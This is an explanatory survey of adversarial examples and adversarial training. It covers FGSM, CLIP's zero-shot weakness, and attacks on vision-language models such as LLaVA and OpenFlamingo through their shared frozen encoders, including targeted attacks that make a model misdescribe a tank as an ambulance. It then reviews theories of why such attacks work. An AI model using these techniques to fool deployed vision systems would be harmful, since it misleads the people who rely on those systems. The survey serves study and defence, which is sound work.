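# Adversarial examples and adversarial training for vision-language models

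## What are adversarial examples and vision-language models?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The best-known examples are photographs with changes too faint for a person to notice, which make a model give an absurd label instead of the correct one. A vision-language model connects images with text. Some of these models score how well a caption fits a picture, while others take a picture and a question and write an answer. Both kinds are vulnerable to adversarial examples, a weakness that researchers first described in ordinary image classifiers in 2013. The main defence, adversarial training (training a model on adversarial examples made to fool it), also comes from work on classifiers.

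### The first searches

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a score for each label on a fixed list. During training, an algorithm adjusts the classifier's weights in small steps to lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong the scores are. Each step uses the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes as each weight changes. An algorithm can also hold the weights fixed and compute the gradient for the pixels, which shows how to change the picture to raise or lower the loss.

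Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, used gradients in this way. They chose a wrong label in advance and looked for the smallest change to the image that would make the network return it. That problem is hard to solve directly, so they solved a softer version, which *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) restates compactly. Write x for the original image, x′ for the altered one and l for the wrong label. The search then minimises

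$$c \cdot \lVert x - x' \rVert_2^2 + \text{loss}_{l}(x'), \qquad \text{with every pixel of } x' \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

The first term is the squared distance between the two images. The second falls as the network's answer moves towards l. The constant c sets the price of changing the picture: if c is too large, the image barely moves and keeps its correct label, and if c is too small, the label flips but the change is bigger than it had to be. Szegedy and colleagues therefore tried different values of c and kept the one that gave the closest successful image. For the minimisation they used L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimisation routine, in a form that respects limits on each variable. It was reliable but slow. (The fast gradient sign method, which two other researchers and Szegedy published a year later, needs only one step.)

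These surprising results started a new field of research. AlexNet, then a well-known image classifier, labelled a series of altered photographs "ostrich", though none showed an ostrich and each looked the same as its original. Random noise was far less effective, so the direction of a change matters far more than its size. On handwritten digits, the network still classified about half correctly under noise so heavy that a person could hardly read them, but it got none of the adversarial digits right.

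Szegedy and colleagues also tried the altered images on networks that hadn't been used to make them. Many of the images fooled those networks too, including networks with a different number of layers or units. Some even fooled networks trained on a separate part of the data, though much less often. This finding was more troubling because it suggests that adversarial examples exploit more than an accident in one network's weights. When the images carry over, an attacker can also make them using their own model, without access to the one they want to fool.

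### Measuring the change and the damage

Szegedy and colleagues asked how small a successful change could be. Most later work turns the question round: it fixes a limit on the change and asks how much damage an attacker can do within it. The limit is the perturbation radius, ε. The usual way to measure the change is the max norm, which is simply the largest change to any single pixel value:

$$\lVert x' - x \rVert_\infty = \max_i |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon.$$

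An ordinary digital image stores red, green and blue for each pixel as whole numbers from 0 to 255. A radius of 4/255 lets each value change by up to four steps on that scale, so a red value of 120 may end up anywhere from 116 to 124, and a value of 255 may fall as low as 251. Because the limit applies to each value separately, all 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 colour image can change at once. The max norm is only a rough measure of what people notice, because turning one white pixel black far exceeds the limit, yet hardly anyone would see it.

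The smallest difference that 8-bit storage can record is 1/255, as Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) point out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) describe changes of 2/255 as completely imperceptible and say that a user paying close attention could notice 4/255. Some papers instead give ε as a decimal on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.05 is nearly 13/255, over three times 4/255, so it helps to convert values to the same scale before comparing results.

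Clean accuracy is a model's accuracy on unaltered inputs. Robust accuracy is its accuracy on inputs altered by a stated attack at a stated radius. An attack can fail even when an adversarial example exists, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound that a better attack could lower. When Schlarmann and colleagues tried to make a chat model print an exact sentence, the attack was much less successful with 500 steps of optimisation than with 10,000, so stopping at 500 would have overstated the model's robustness.

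Attacks differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker uses the target model's weights to compute gradients. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the adversarial image on one model, called the surrogate, and uses it against another. White-box attacks are a harder test of a defence, but transfer attacks are often the only option against a commercial system whose weights are secret.

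Attacks also differ in the attacker's goal. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model makes any error, while a targeted attack must produce a particular wrong output. For models that write text, Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, count an untargeted attack as a success when the model's description no longer reflects the main content of the picture. Their targeted attack must make the model describe a second picture chosen by the attacker, for example by describing a photograph of a tank as "an ambulance".

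### CLIP and zero-shot classification

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, isn't limited to a fixed list of labels as older classifiers are. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million pairs of images and accompanying text from the internet. It has two networks, an image encoder that turns a picture into a vector (a long row of numbers) and a text encoder that turns text into a vector of the same length. These vectors are called embeddings. CLIP compares two embeddings by their cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

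Training is contrastive, which means that the model learns by telling right pairs from wrong ones. Take a batch of N images with their N captions and compute the similarity of every image with every caption. N of these pairings are real and the other N² − N are mismatches. Training raises the similarities of the real pairs relative to the rest. If c_ij is the similarity of image i and caption j, the loss is

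$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s c_{ii}}}{\sum_{j} e^{s c_{ij}}} + \log\frac{e^{s c_{ii}}}{\sum_{j} e^{s c_{ji}}}\right].$$

The first fraction is the probability that the model gives to the right caption for image i among all captions in the batch. The second is the probability of the right image for caption i. The model learns the multiplier s along with its weights, and Radford and colleagues capped it at 100 because training became unstable beyond that. Their batches held 32,768 pairs, so the model compared each image with 32,767 wrong captions.

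Once trained, CLIP can classify pictures without further training, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes a short description of each class, typically "A photo of a dog." or "A photo of a cat.", and the text encoder embeds each one. The image encoder embeds the picture, and CLIP predicts the class whose description has the embedding most similar to the picture's. The best CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy this way on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. That matched an earlier network trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled training images, none of which CLIP used.

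A small invented example shows where the weakness lies. Suppose that a picture of a dog has a similarity of 0.27 with the "dog" description and 0.24 with the "cat" description. Multiplied by 100, these become 27 and 24, and the probability of "dog" is

$$\frac{e^{27}}{e^{27}+e^{24}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-3}} \approx 0.95.$$

So a gap of 0.03 is enough to make the model 95% confident. The picture's embedding lies about 74 degrees from the "dog" description and 76 degrees from the "cat" description. If an attacker moves the picture's embedding so that "dog" drops to 0.25 and "cat" rises to 0.26, the model assigns "cat" a probability of 73%. If the two original values are swapped, the model is 95% confident in the wrong answer.

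The similarities in this example are about right for a picture and its own description, because even well-matched pairs can have a similarity far below 1. *OpenFlamingo* (Gao, Awadalla and colleagues, 2023) reports that the builders of LAION-2B, a public collection of two billion images with captions, kept pairs with a CLIP similarity of 0.28 or more. For a second dataset, the cut-off was 0.24.

Narrow gaps do harm because small changes to the pixels can make much larger changes to the embedding. *Bridging the Task Gap* (2025) explains that, since images and text share one space, an attacker can follow the gradient through the image encoder and push the embedding towards the wrong description. Schlarmann and colleagues measured the effect on ViT-L/14, a widely used version of CLIP. Its clean accuracy on ImageNet was 74.9%, but its robust accuracy under a white-box attack at 2/255 was 0.0%,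 because the attack found a successful change for practically every picture. The average over 13 other datasets also fell from 73.1% to 0.0%.

### From CLIP to models that answer in text

CLIP can only rank descriptions, while a generative vision-language model can write them. The way to build one with the least compute is to join an existing image encoder to an existing language model. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) presented LLaVA, which is about the simplest working example of this design.

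LLaVA's image encoder is CLIP's ViT-L/14, which cuts the picture into square patches and produces a vector for each. LLaVA uses this grid of vectors rather than the single summary vector used in zero-shot classification. A projection matrix W multiplies each vector to give it the same length as the vectors that represent words in the language model, a chat model called Vicuna. Vicuna receives the projected vectors alongside the user's question, as though they were words in the prompt, and writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

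Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA in two stages, keeping the image encoder's weights frozen throughout. In the first stage, they trained only W, using 595,000 images with captions, so that Vicuna could use the image vectors. In the second, they trained W and Vicuna together on 158,000 examples of instructions and answers about images. LLaVA-1.5, the version that many robustness studies use, replaced W with a small two-layer network and raised the input size from 224 × 224 to 336 × 336 pixels, as *StableLLaVA* (2023) notes.

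OpenFlamingo, an open replication of Google DeepMind's Flamingo model, connects the image encoder to the language model differently. Gao and colleagues pass the encoder's patch vectors through a small trainable network called the resampler. They also insert new layers into a frozen language model, which let it use the image as it processes text. The five OpenFlamingo models have 3 to 9 billion parameters and use language models from two families, MPT and RedPajama. All five use the same frozen image encoder, which is again CLIP's ViT-L/14.

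Because builders reuse encoders, one weak encoder is a problem for every system built on it. The language model receives only the encoder's vectors, not the pixels. If an attacker alters an image so that its vectors resemble those of an ambulance picture, even a capable language model has little information with which to detect the error. And because the builders froze the encoder, its weights in the finished system are the same ones that anyone can download and use to compute gradients.

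Schlarmann and colleagues tested whether adversarial images made against one system also fool another. They made images against OpenFlamingo at 4/255 and showed them to LLaVA-1.5, then did the reverse. They scored the captions with CIDEr, which measures agreement with human-written captions (higher is better). LLaVA's score fell from 115.5 on clean images to 25.5 on the images made against OpenFlamingo, and OpenFlamingo's fell from 79.7 to 8.3 on the images made against LLaVA. The two systems have different language models and different connecting parts, so the encoder they share probably explains these drops.

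An attacker can compute an adversarial image without using the language model. Zini and colleagues computed gradients through the image encoder alone, which held between 1.6% and 18% of the parameters in the four open models they attacked. The 3-billion-parameter and 72-billion-parameter Qwen models share an encoder, which makes up 0.9% of the larger model, so attacking the larger one takes no more computation. At a radius of 0.05, untargeted attacks, which only try to spoil the answer, succeeded at least 93% of the time on every model. Targeted attacks, which try to dictate a new answer by using a randomly chosen second picture as the goal, were far less reliable. They succeeded 41% of the time on Granite-Vision and 2% on Phi-3.5-Vision.

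Attacks are also harder when the target's encoder is secret. The attacker usually computes the adversarial image on a public CLIP model and hopes that it also fools the target. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) explains that this works only if the change also disturbs the target's own encoder, which may have a different patch size or different training data. A system with a private encoder is therefore less exposed than LLaVA or OpenFlamingo, but secrecy alone may not protect it, because Szegedy and colleagues found that adversarial examples can transfer between separately trained networks.

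## What did Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy show in 2014?

The first searches found adversarial examples but didn't show why they exist. Szegedy and colleagues guessed that they occupy low-probability pockets, scattered so densely through the space of images that nearly every image has one nearby. Others suspected that deep networks are too nonlinear or overfit their training data. Goodfellow and colleagues argued instead that networks behave too much like linear functions. This explanation has held up less well than the attack and training method it led to. The attack needs only one gradient computation, so it was fast enough to produce fresh adversarial examples at every step of training.

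### How small changes add up

The argument starts with a linear classifier, which multiplies each of its n inputs by a weight and adds up the results. Write x for the inputs and w for the weights. The sum w·x is the activation, and the classifier picks one class if the activation is above a threshold and the other class if it is below. When an attacker adds a change η to the image, the activation becomes

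$$w\cdot(x+\eta) = w\cdot x + w\cdot\eta.$$

The attacker wants the last term to be as large as possible but may not move any input by more than ε. The best choice is to move every input by exactly ε, upwards where its weight is positive and downwards where its weight is negative, so that η = ε·sign(w). Each input then adds ε times the size of its weight. If the mean absolute weight is m, the total is

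$$w\cdot\eta = \varepsilon\sum_{i=1}^{n}|w_i| = \varepsilon m n.$$

As the number of inputs n increases, the max norm of the change stays at ε, but the effect on the activation grows in proportion to n.

A 32 × 32 colour image has n = 3,072 values. If every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, the average weight size m is 0.01. Changing each value by ε = 8/255 in the direction of its weight's sign adds about 0.0003 to the activation per value, or about 0.96 in total. If each value instead changes by the same amount in a random direction, most of the contributions cancel, and their sum has a standard deviation of ε·m·√n, or about 0.017. The aligned change is therefore √n, or about 55, times as large as typical noise. If a logistic function (an S-shaped curve) turns the activation into a probability, an activation of 0.48 gives 62%. An aligned change with the signs reversed can lower that to 38%,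 while typical noise moves it by less than half a percentage point. This fits the early finding that random noise is far less effective than a deliberate change.

Goodfellow and colleagues called the effect "accidental steganography", after the practice of hiding messages in pictures. A linear classifier responds to the signal that lines up with its weights, even if other signals in the image are much stronger.

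Designers keep deep networks close to linear because that makes them easier to train. The rectified linear unit (ReLU), a common building block, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero. The maxout networks in most of the 2014 experiments use units that return the largest of several linear functions. Even sigmoid units, which follow an S-shaped curve, usually operate on the part of the curve that is nearly straight.

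### The fast gradient sign method

If a network is roughly linear near an image, an attacker can treat it as a linear classifier. Let J(θ, x, y) be the loss of a network with weights θ on an image x with the correct label y. For a small change η, the loss is approximately

$$J(\theta, x+\eta, y) \approx J(\theta, x, y) + \eta\cdot\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y),$$

where ∇ₓJ is the gradient of the loss for the pixels. The last term has the same form as w·η, with the gradient in place of the weights, so the best change has the same form too:

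$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It needs only one pass of backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients, so it is much faster than the L-BFGS search. Taking the sign discards the size of each gradient, so a pixel that barely affects the loss changes by as much as one that affects it strongly. This is sensible under the max norm, which measures only the largest change to any pixel, so changing more pixels by the same amount doesn't increase it.

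Goodfellow and colleagues tested the method mainly on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and a radius of 0.25. That is about 64/255, far more than attacks on photographs usually allow. They justified this radius by noting that MNIST pixels are nearly binary, roughly "ink" or "no ink", and that people read the altered digits without difficulty. A softmax classifier, a linear model that gives a probability for each digit, misclassified 99.9% of the altered digits with an average confidence of 79.3%. A maxout network misclassified 89.4% with an average confidence of 97.6%.

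The attack also worked on photographs. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a convolutional maxout network made errors on 87.15% of the altered images at ε = 0.1. That radius applies to preprocessed images with a standard deviation of about 0.5, so it doesn't convert directly to units of 1/255. The best-known example is a photograph of a panda that GoogLeNet, a large ImageNet classifier, labeled differently after a change of ε = 0.007. On GoogLeNet's input scale, 0.007 corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image.

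For logistic regression, a linear classifier, FGSM is exact, meaning that no other change within the radius increases the loss more. A logistic regression model that distinguished 3s from 7s with 1.6% error had 99% error after the attack at ε = 0.25.

Goodfellow and colleagues also found some direct evidence of linearity in deep networks. When they varied ε along the attack direction for a picture of a 4, the maxout network's score for each digit changed in nearly straight segments. The wrong answers persisted over a wide range of ε, which suggests that adversarial examples are not confined to tiny pockets of the input space.

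They also compared these networks with a radial basis function (RBF) network, which gives a high score only to inputs close to a stored pattern. The RBF network was wrong on 55.4% of its FGSM digits at the same radius, but its average confidence in those errors was just 1.2%, against 60.6% on clean digits. On images of random noise, where any answer with a probability above 50% counted as an error, the maxout network made errors on 98.35% of the images and the RBF network on none. The linear account predicts the maxout network's misplaced confidence, because a linear function becomes more extreme the further an input lies from the training data. However, RBF networks generalise poorly, and attempts to train deeper versions left high error even on the training images.

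### Training on the attack

A shallow linear model can't give the same answer everywhere near one training image and a different answer near another. A network with a hidden layer can represent such a function if the layer is large enough, but ordinary training gives it no reason to do so. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore added adversarial examples to the loss:

$$\tilde{J}(\theta,x,y) = \alpha\,J(\theta,x,y) + (1-\alpha)\,J\big(\theta,\; x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y)),\; y\big).$$

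They set α = 0.5, so clean and adversarial inputs each had half the weight. This was their first guess, and it worked well enough that they didn't try other values. At every step, the algorithm computes new adversarial examples against the current weights. A fixed set made at the start would soon be out of date, because the network could learn to handle those images while remaining vulnerable to new ones. Szegedy and colleagues had already trained on a mixture of clean and adversarial images, but L-BFGS required so much computation that it limited their experiments.

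The first result was a small gain in clean accuracy. A maxout network with 240 units per layer had an error rate of 0.94% on the clean MNIST test set with ordinary training and 0.84% with adversarial training. The difference is ten of the 10,000 test digits, which could partly be chance. The researchers then enlarged the network to 1,600 units per layer and chose when to stop training by the error on adversarial validation images, because the clean validation error had become too flat to guide them. Five training runs with these changes gave an average clean error of 0.782%.

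The fall in error from 0.94% to 0.782% includes the effects of a larger network and a new stopping rule. With ordinary training, the larger network did worse, with an error of 1.14%, so size alone doesn't account for the gain. The 0.782% average was the best result reported for this version of the task, though statistically indistinguishable from an earlier 0.79%. This is good evidence that adversarial training can act as a regulariser, which reduces overfitting, but it comes from one easy dataset.

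Robustness improved much more, with error on FGSM examples at ε = 0.25 falling from 89.4% to 17.9%. The new network's confidence was still high on the examples it misclassified, averaging 81.4%.

The 17.9% figure measures resistance to the one-step attack only, and the same experiments suggest it was too optimistic. Adversarial examples made on the original network caused 19.6% error on the adversarially trained one, slightly more than examples made with the trained network's own gradients. An attacker who knows the weights should never do worse than one who doesn't. At least 19.6% of the test digits therefore had an adversarial example within the radius, and the one-step attack on the trained network missed some of them. Networks trained only on one-step attacks later failed against projected gradient descent, which takes many small steps.

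Goodfellow and colleagues also recognised that gradient descent can't account for how the attack will change when the weights change during this training, because the sign function's derivative is zero almost everywhere. They tried smoother attacks without this problem, such as adding the scaled gradient itself, but training on these improved clean accuracy much less, perhaps because they were easier for the network to resist.

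### Noise, weight decay and ensembles

Training with random noise, a simpler way to expose the network to points near each training image, gave little or no protection. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one maxout network with ε added to or subtracted from each pixel at random and another with noise drawn evenly between −ε and ε. Their error rates on FGSM digits were 86.2% and 90.4%, about the same as with no defence. By the arithmetic above, random changes mostly cancel, so training almost never includes the aligned changes that cause the errors. Adversarial training can be seen as a search through the noise for the few examples that do include them.

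Weight decay, which penalises large weights during training, is a closer relative. For logistic regression with labels y = ±1 and an offset b, the ordinary loss is ζ(−y(w·x + b)), where ζ(z) = log(1 + eᶻ). The worst change within radius ε lowers the margin y(w·x + b) by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which mathematicians write ‖w‖₁. Adversarial training therefore minimises the average of

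$$\zeta\big(\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1 - y(w\cdot x+b)\big).$$

L1 weight decay also uses ‖w‖₁, but adds it to the loss outside ζ. The position matters because ζ becomes flat when the classifier is right by a wide margin. If ε‖w‖₁ is 1, the attack raises the loss by 0.62 for an example on the boundary, where the margin is 0, but by only 0.01 for an example with a margin of 5. The adversarial penalty therefore fades once the classifier has enough margin, while weight decay keeps pushing the weights down.

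Weight decay overestimates the damage even more in a deep network. Adversarial training of a maxout network had worked well with ε = 0.25. When Goodfellow and colleagues instead applied weight decay to the network's first layer, a coefficient of 0.0025, a hundred times smaller, was already too strong and left the network with over 5% error on its training images. Smaller coefficients allowed normal training but did not reduce error on clean images.

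Combining several networks gave little protection. An ensemble of twelve maxout networks, each trained from a different random start, had 91.1% error when the attack targeted the whole ensemble and 87.9% when it used only one member's gradients. The members evidently shared most of their weaknesses, rather than having separate quirks that would average out. Training a model to represent the images as well as their labels didn't help either. One such model, with a clean error of 0.88%, got 97.5% of its FGSM digits wrong.

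### The first account of why attacks transfer

The transfer results of Szegedy and colleagues had already suggested that adversarial examples are more than accidents of one network's weights, and the ensemble result supports this. Separate networks also often assign the same wrong label to an adversarial example, which overfitting does not easily explain.

The linear account explains the shared failures in two ways. First, an attack only needs a direction that has a positive dot product with the gradient of the loss, and a large enough ε, so many directions work. Second, different networks trained on the same task learn similar functions. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that they all resemble the linear classifier trained on the same data. Since that classifier's weights change little from one sample of the data to another, an adversarial direction for one network is likely to be adversarial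 for the next.

To test this, they made adversarial examples on a deep maxout network and gave them to a softmax classifier, which is linear, and to an RBF network. When the softmax classifier and the maxout network both got an example wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. The RBF network and the maxout network did so 54.3% of the time. The linear model agreed with the maxout network more often, as predicted, but the RBF network's agreement was also well above what random choices among nine wrong digits would produce. The researchers accepted that their hypothesis didn't explain every shared error.

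Adversarial examples transferred unevenly between the ordinary and adversarially trained maxout networks. Those made from the ordinary network caused 19.6% error on the adversarially trained one. Those made from the adversarially trained network caused 40.9% error on the ordinary one, less than half the 89.4% caused by examples made from the ordinary network's own gradients. Adversarial training seems to have moved the directions in which the network is vulnerable away from those of ordinary networks, though not completely. The adversarially trained network's weights also became more localised and easier to interpret, another sign that it had learned a somewhat different function.

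### Is linearity the cause?

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, accepted that linear models can have adversarial examples but denied that linearity explains them. Their first objection was that the attacker's contribution, ε·m·n, grows with the number of inputs, but the original activation w·x does too, so the ratio between them can stay the same.

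They checked this by enlarging MNIST's 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 pixels to 200 × 200, which multiplies the number of inputs by about 51. A linear classifier had a 2.7% error rate at both sizes. To make it misclassify 99% of the digits, they needed changes with a Euclidean length of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Both come to about 0.16 per pixel when spread over the whole image, so the extra inputs hadn't made the classifier more fragile.

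The objection is sound for enlarged pictures, where the extra pixels repeat the same evidence about the class. It would be weaker if the extra inputs carried no evidence but still had sizeable weights, because their contributions to w·x would then tend to cancel, but an attacker could still make them add up. So a classifier's fragility depends on how it distributes its weights over its inputs, not just on how many inputs it has.

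In a second test, Tanay and Griffin trained a linear classifier that had no adversarial examples. The left half of each image was random noise, and the right half was all black or all white, depending on the class. The learned weights were near zero on the left and uniform on the right. Changing the classifier's answer requires turning the black half grey and then towards white, which a person would also see.

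Their alternative starts from the fact that real images occupy only a thin part of the space of possible images. A classifier's boundary must separate the classes within that thin part, but the boundary also extends outside it, where the training data hardly constrain its angle. If the boundary tilts so that it lies close to the data, a small change to an image that moves it off the data also moves it across the boundary.

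For example, suppose each input has two measurements. The first is centred at −1 for one class and +1 for the other, and the second stays within a few thousandths of zero for every input. One classifier uses only the sign of the first measurement. Another adds 100 times the second measurement to the first and uses the sign of the sum. On real inputs the added term is usually around 0.1 in size, so the two classifiers almost always agree. But an attacker can fool the second classifier on a typical input by changing the second measurement by just over 0.01, while fooling the first classifier requires a change of about 1.

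For linear classifiers, Tanay and Griffin measured this tilt as an angle from the nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns each image to the class with the closer average. They calculated that the tilt can change greatly with little effect on ordinary accuracy. If the data have a million times less variance in one direction than in another, tilting the boundary from 10% to 90% of a right angle changes only 0.2% of the classifications. On the 3s and 7s, the tilt grew from 4.8% of a right angle with strong regularisation to 92% with weak regularisation, and test error was lowest in between. The weakly regularised classifiers had overfitted, and the changes that fooled them were faint and looked like noise, much as they did for GoogLeNet. The changes that fooled a well-regularised linear model were easily visible and resembled an average 3 minus an average 7.

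This account better describes how an accurate classifier can be fragile, and it explains why perturbations can look like noise. The experiments used linear models, so it remained a hypothesis that deep networks are fragile for the same reason. Even in linear models, regularisation no longer prevented strong adversarial examples after some standard preprocessing steps. If overfitting causes the tilt, the account also fails to explain the transfer results, since separately trained networks would have to overfit in the same directions. But it may explain why adversarial training made the maxout network's weights more interpretable. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that such training removes the tilt along directions in which the data barely vary, which would keep the gradients closer to directions in which real images differ.

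Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested the assumption of linearity directly. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, meaning it behaves as one linear function until some unit switches on or off, then as another. They wrote an algorithm that finds every such switch along a straight line between two images. If a network were linear between an image and its FGSM version, the line between them would contain no switches, but they found many.

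Networks also tended to be less linear along the attack direction than along a random one. For ordinarily trained networks in one set of tests, the FGSM line crossed a median of 1.36 times as many linear pieces per unit of length as a random line. The middle half of the ratios ran from 0.99 to 1.76, so there were many exceptions. A network can still be nearly linear across many pieces if their slopes are similar, so Sotoudeh and Thakur compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients further along the line and found an average error above 250%.

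That rules out the strict version of the 2014 explanation, on which an image and its adversarial version lie on the same linear piece. FGSM can still succeed, because it requires only that the loss rises overall along the chosen direction, and the full gradient can change greatly in thousands of other directions without preventing this. Sotoudeh and Thakur's result for robust networks is harder to reconcile with the 2014 account. They found up to five times fewer linear pieces in robustly trained networks than in ordinary ones, whereas one would expect robust networks to be less linear if too much linearity caused adversarial examples. A gentle slope may protect them instead. Goodfellow and colleagues did call for models that behave more stably near each input, but such models evidently needn't be more nonlinear.

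### Predictive but fragile features

A network fooled by an adversarial example may be correctly applying what it learned in training. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that ordinary images contain patterns that people don't notice but that help predict the label. Training rewards only accuracy, so it doesn't favor features like ears and tails over these patterns.

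They define a feature f as any function that turns an image into a number. With two classes labelled y = ±1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, and robustly useful if it still does so after the worst allowed change δ:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\; y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0.$$

A feature is useful but non-robust if it meets the first condition for some ρ but does not meet the second for any γ. Relying on such a feature improves a classifier's clean accuracy, but an attacker can reverse the feature.

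In one experiment, Ilyas and colleagues made a small change to each training image so that an ordinary classifier would assign it to a chosen target class, then labelled the image with that class. To a person, the new labels look wrong, such as a dog labelled as a cat. A new network trained only on these images still did well on ordinary, correctly labelled test images. The adversarial changes were the only reliable link between the images and their labels, so they must have contained patterns that help to recognise real cats.

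*Robust Feature Leakage*, a published comment on the experiment, suggested that the changes might also carry faint traces of features that people recognise, and that the new network might learn from those traces. Ilyas and colleagues agreed that such leakage can happen but pointed to a version of the experiment that controls for it. In that version, the original class determines the target, so all dogs, for example, receive the same wrong label. Visible dog features then teach the network the wrong answer for real dogs. The network still performs well above chance on the ordinary test set, so it must have learned from the fragile features.

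In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that mostly kept the features used by an adversarially trained network. Ordinary training on this set produced some robustness, but how much depends heavily on the test. When Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, robust accuracy at 8/255 was 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. They concluded that the supposedly robust images still contained fragile features. Filtering the data is thus a poor substitute for adversarial training, though the mislabelled images remain strong evidence that the fragile features exist.

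This theory explains transfer without assuming linearity. Two networks trained on similar data learn the same fragile features, so a change that reverses those features fools both. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged that the theory doesn't cover every case, since other researchers had constructed adversarial examples that don't use such features.

Crawford and colleagues measured how common these exceptions are. For each network under attack, they trained four more that differed only in their random starting weights. If an adversarial image also changes the predictions of those four, it probably alters a feature that all of the networks have learned. If their predictions barely change, the image exploits what the researchers call a bug, a flaw specific to one network's weights. On CIFAR-10, a sizeable share of the successful adversarial examples were bugs at small perturbation radii, while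 at larger radii most altered shared features.

The bugs were also easy to disturb. Crawford and colleagues made two sets of targeted examples at 16/255, one in the usual way and one with a method that avoids transfer, then applied random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes. The usual examples kept their false label 95.1% of the time, compared with 3.9% for the non-transferring ones. The network classified 85.7% of the non-transferring examples correctly. Adversarial training protected against bugs at small radii and raised the radius at which feature-based attacks replaced them to about 32/255 on CIFAR-10. This suggests that features and bugs both exist, in shares that depend on the radius. The researchers expect many cases to lie between the two.

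### Features that share directions

Ilyas and colleagues did not explain why a useful feature is so easy to reverse. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that some fragile features are entangled with robust ones, so a pattern with no visible meaning can activate a meaningful feature. Two papers from 2025 propose a more specific mechanism, superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions.

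Suppose that a layer has m dimensions and represents each feature as a direction, or unit vector, v. Up to m directions can be at right angles to one another, so that activating one has no effect on the rest. With more than m features, some must overlap. If aᵢ is the strength of feature i, the network's reading of feature j is

$$a_j + \sum_{i\neq j} a_i\,(v_j\cdot v_i).$$

The sum is interference from the other features. Ordinary images activate few features at once, so the interference stays small. An attacker can activate many features slightly, each in the direction that helps the attack. If 200 features each overlap with the target by 0.05 and the attacker changes each by 0.1, the target's reading rises by 1. This is the same ε·m·n calculation, with features instead of pixels.

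Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea in a toy network that had to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then recover them. Making the features rarer in the data increased superposition, and vulnerability rose with it, apart from one dip. Adversarial training reduced superposition. These experiments show that superposition and vulnerability influence each other, but only in a toy network.

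Gorton and Lewis could change the robustness of ResNet18, a standard image classifier, but they couldn't change its superposition and had to estimate it indirectly. They used sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to describe a layer's activity with a few features. The autoencoders described robust classifiers more accurately, as expected if those classifiers had less superposition. In the last stage of the network, images from attacks with many steps activated 2.8 times as many features as clean images, while images from FGSM activated only 1.02 times as many. These results fit the theory, but they don't show how much of the classifier's vulnerability comes from superposition.

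Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, predicted adversarial attacks on a small linear network. They derived the best perturbation from the directions of the class features, and attacks found by gradient steps matched it closely, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. When they gave the network as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attack attempts produced no adversarial examples.

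They also proposed that attacks transfer when two networks arrange their features in the same way, because the same perturbation is then best against both. Stevinson and colleagues controlled the arrangement by varying correlations in the training data. With uncorrelated inputs, networks from different random starts arranged their features differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. The rate rose to 33% when inputs were correlated in pairs and to 98% when correlations linked all the classes. The older accounts predict that networks trained on similar data should share weaknesses, while this one also predicts when they won't.

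The evidence is weaker for realistic classifiers. On CIFAR-10, Stevinson and colleagues made a vision transformer, a modern type of image network, pass its information through a narrow layer before the final classification. When that layer had two dimensions for ten classes, the overlaps between class directions predicted an attack's side effects on the other classes with a correlation of 0.89, but the network's clean accuracy was only 58.7%. With ten dimensions, accuracy rose to 89.3% and the correlation fell to 0.16. Superposition can cause adversarial examples, but Stevinson and colleagues say it isn't necessary for them.

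### What each account explains

These explanations overlap. A feature may be fragile because it shares a direction with other features, and a gradient step can exploit it because the network is at least roughly linear. Still, each explanation fits some observations better than the others do.

| Account | Observations it explains | Observations it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Linearity (Goodfellow and colleagues) | One gradient step is often enough; random noise of the same size does little; wrong answers persist over a range of ε | Some linear classifiers have no adversarial examples; robust networks are more linear |
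| Boundary tilting (Tanay and Griffin) | Accurate classifiers can be fragile; overfitted linear models have noise-like perturbations | Separately trained networks fail on the same images |
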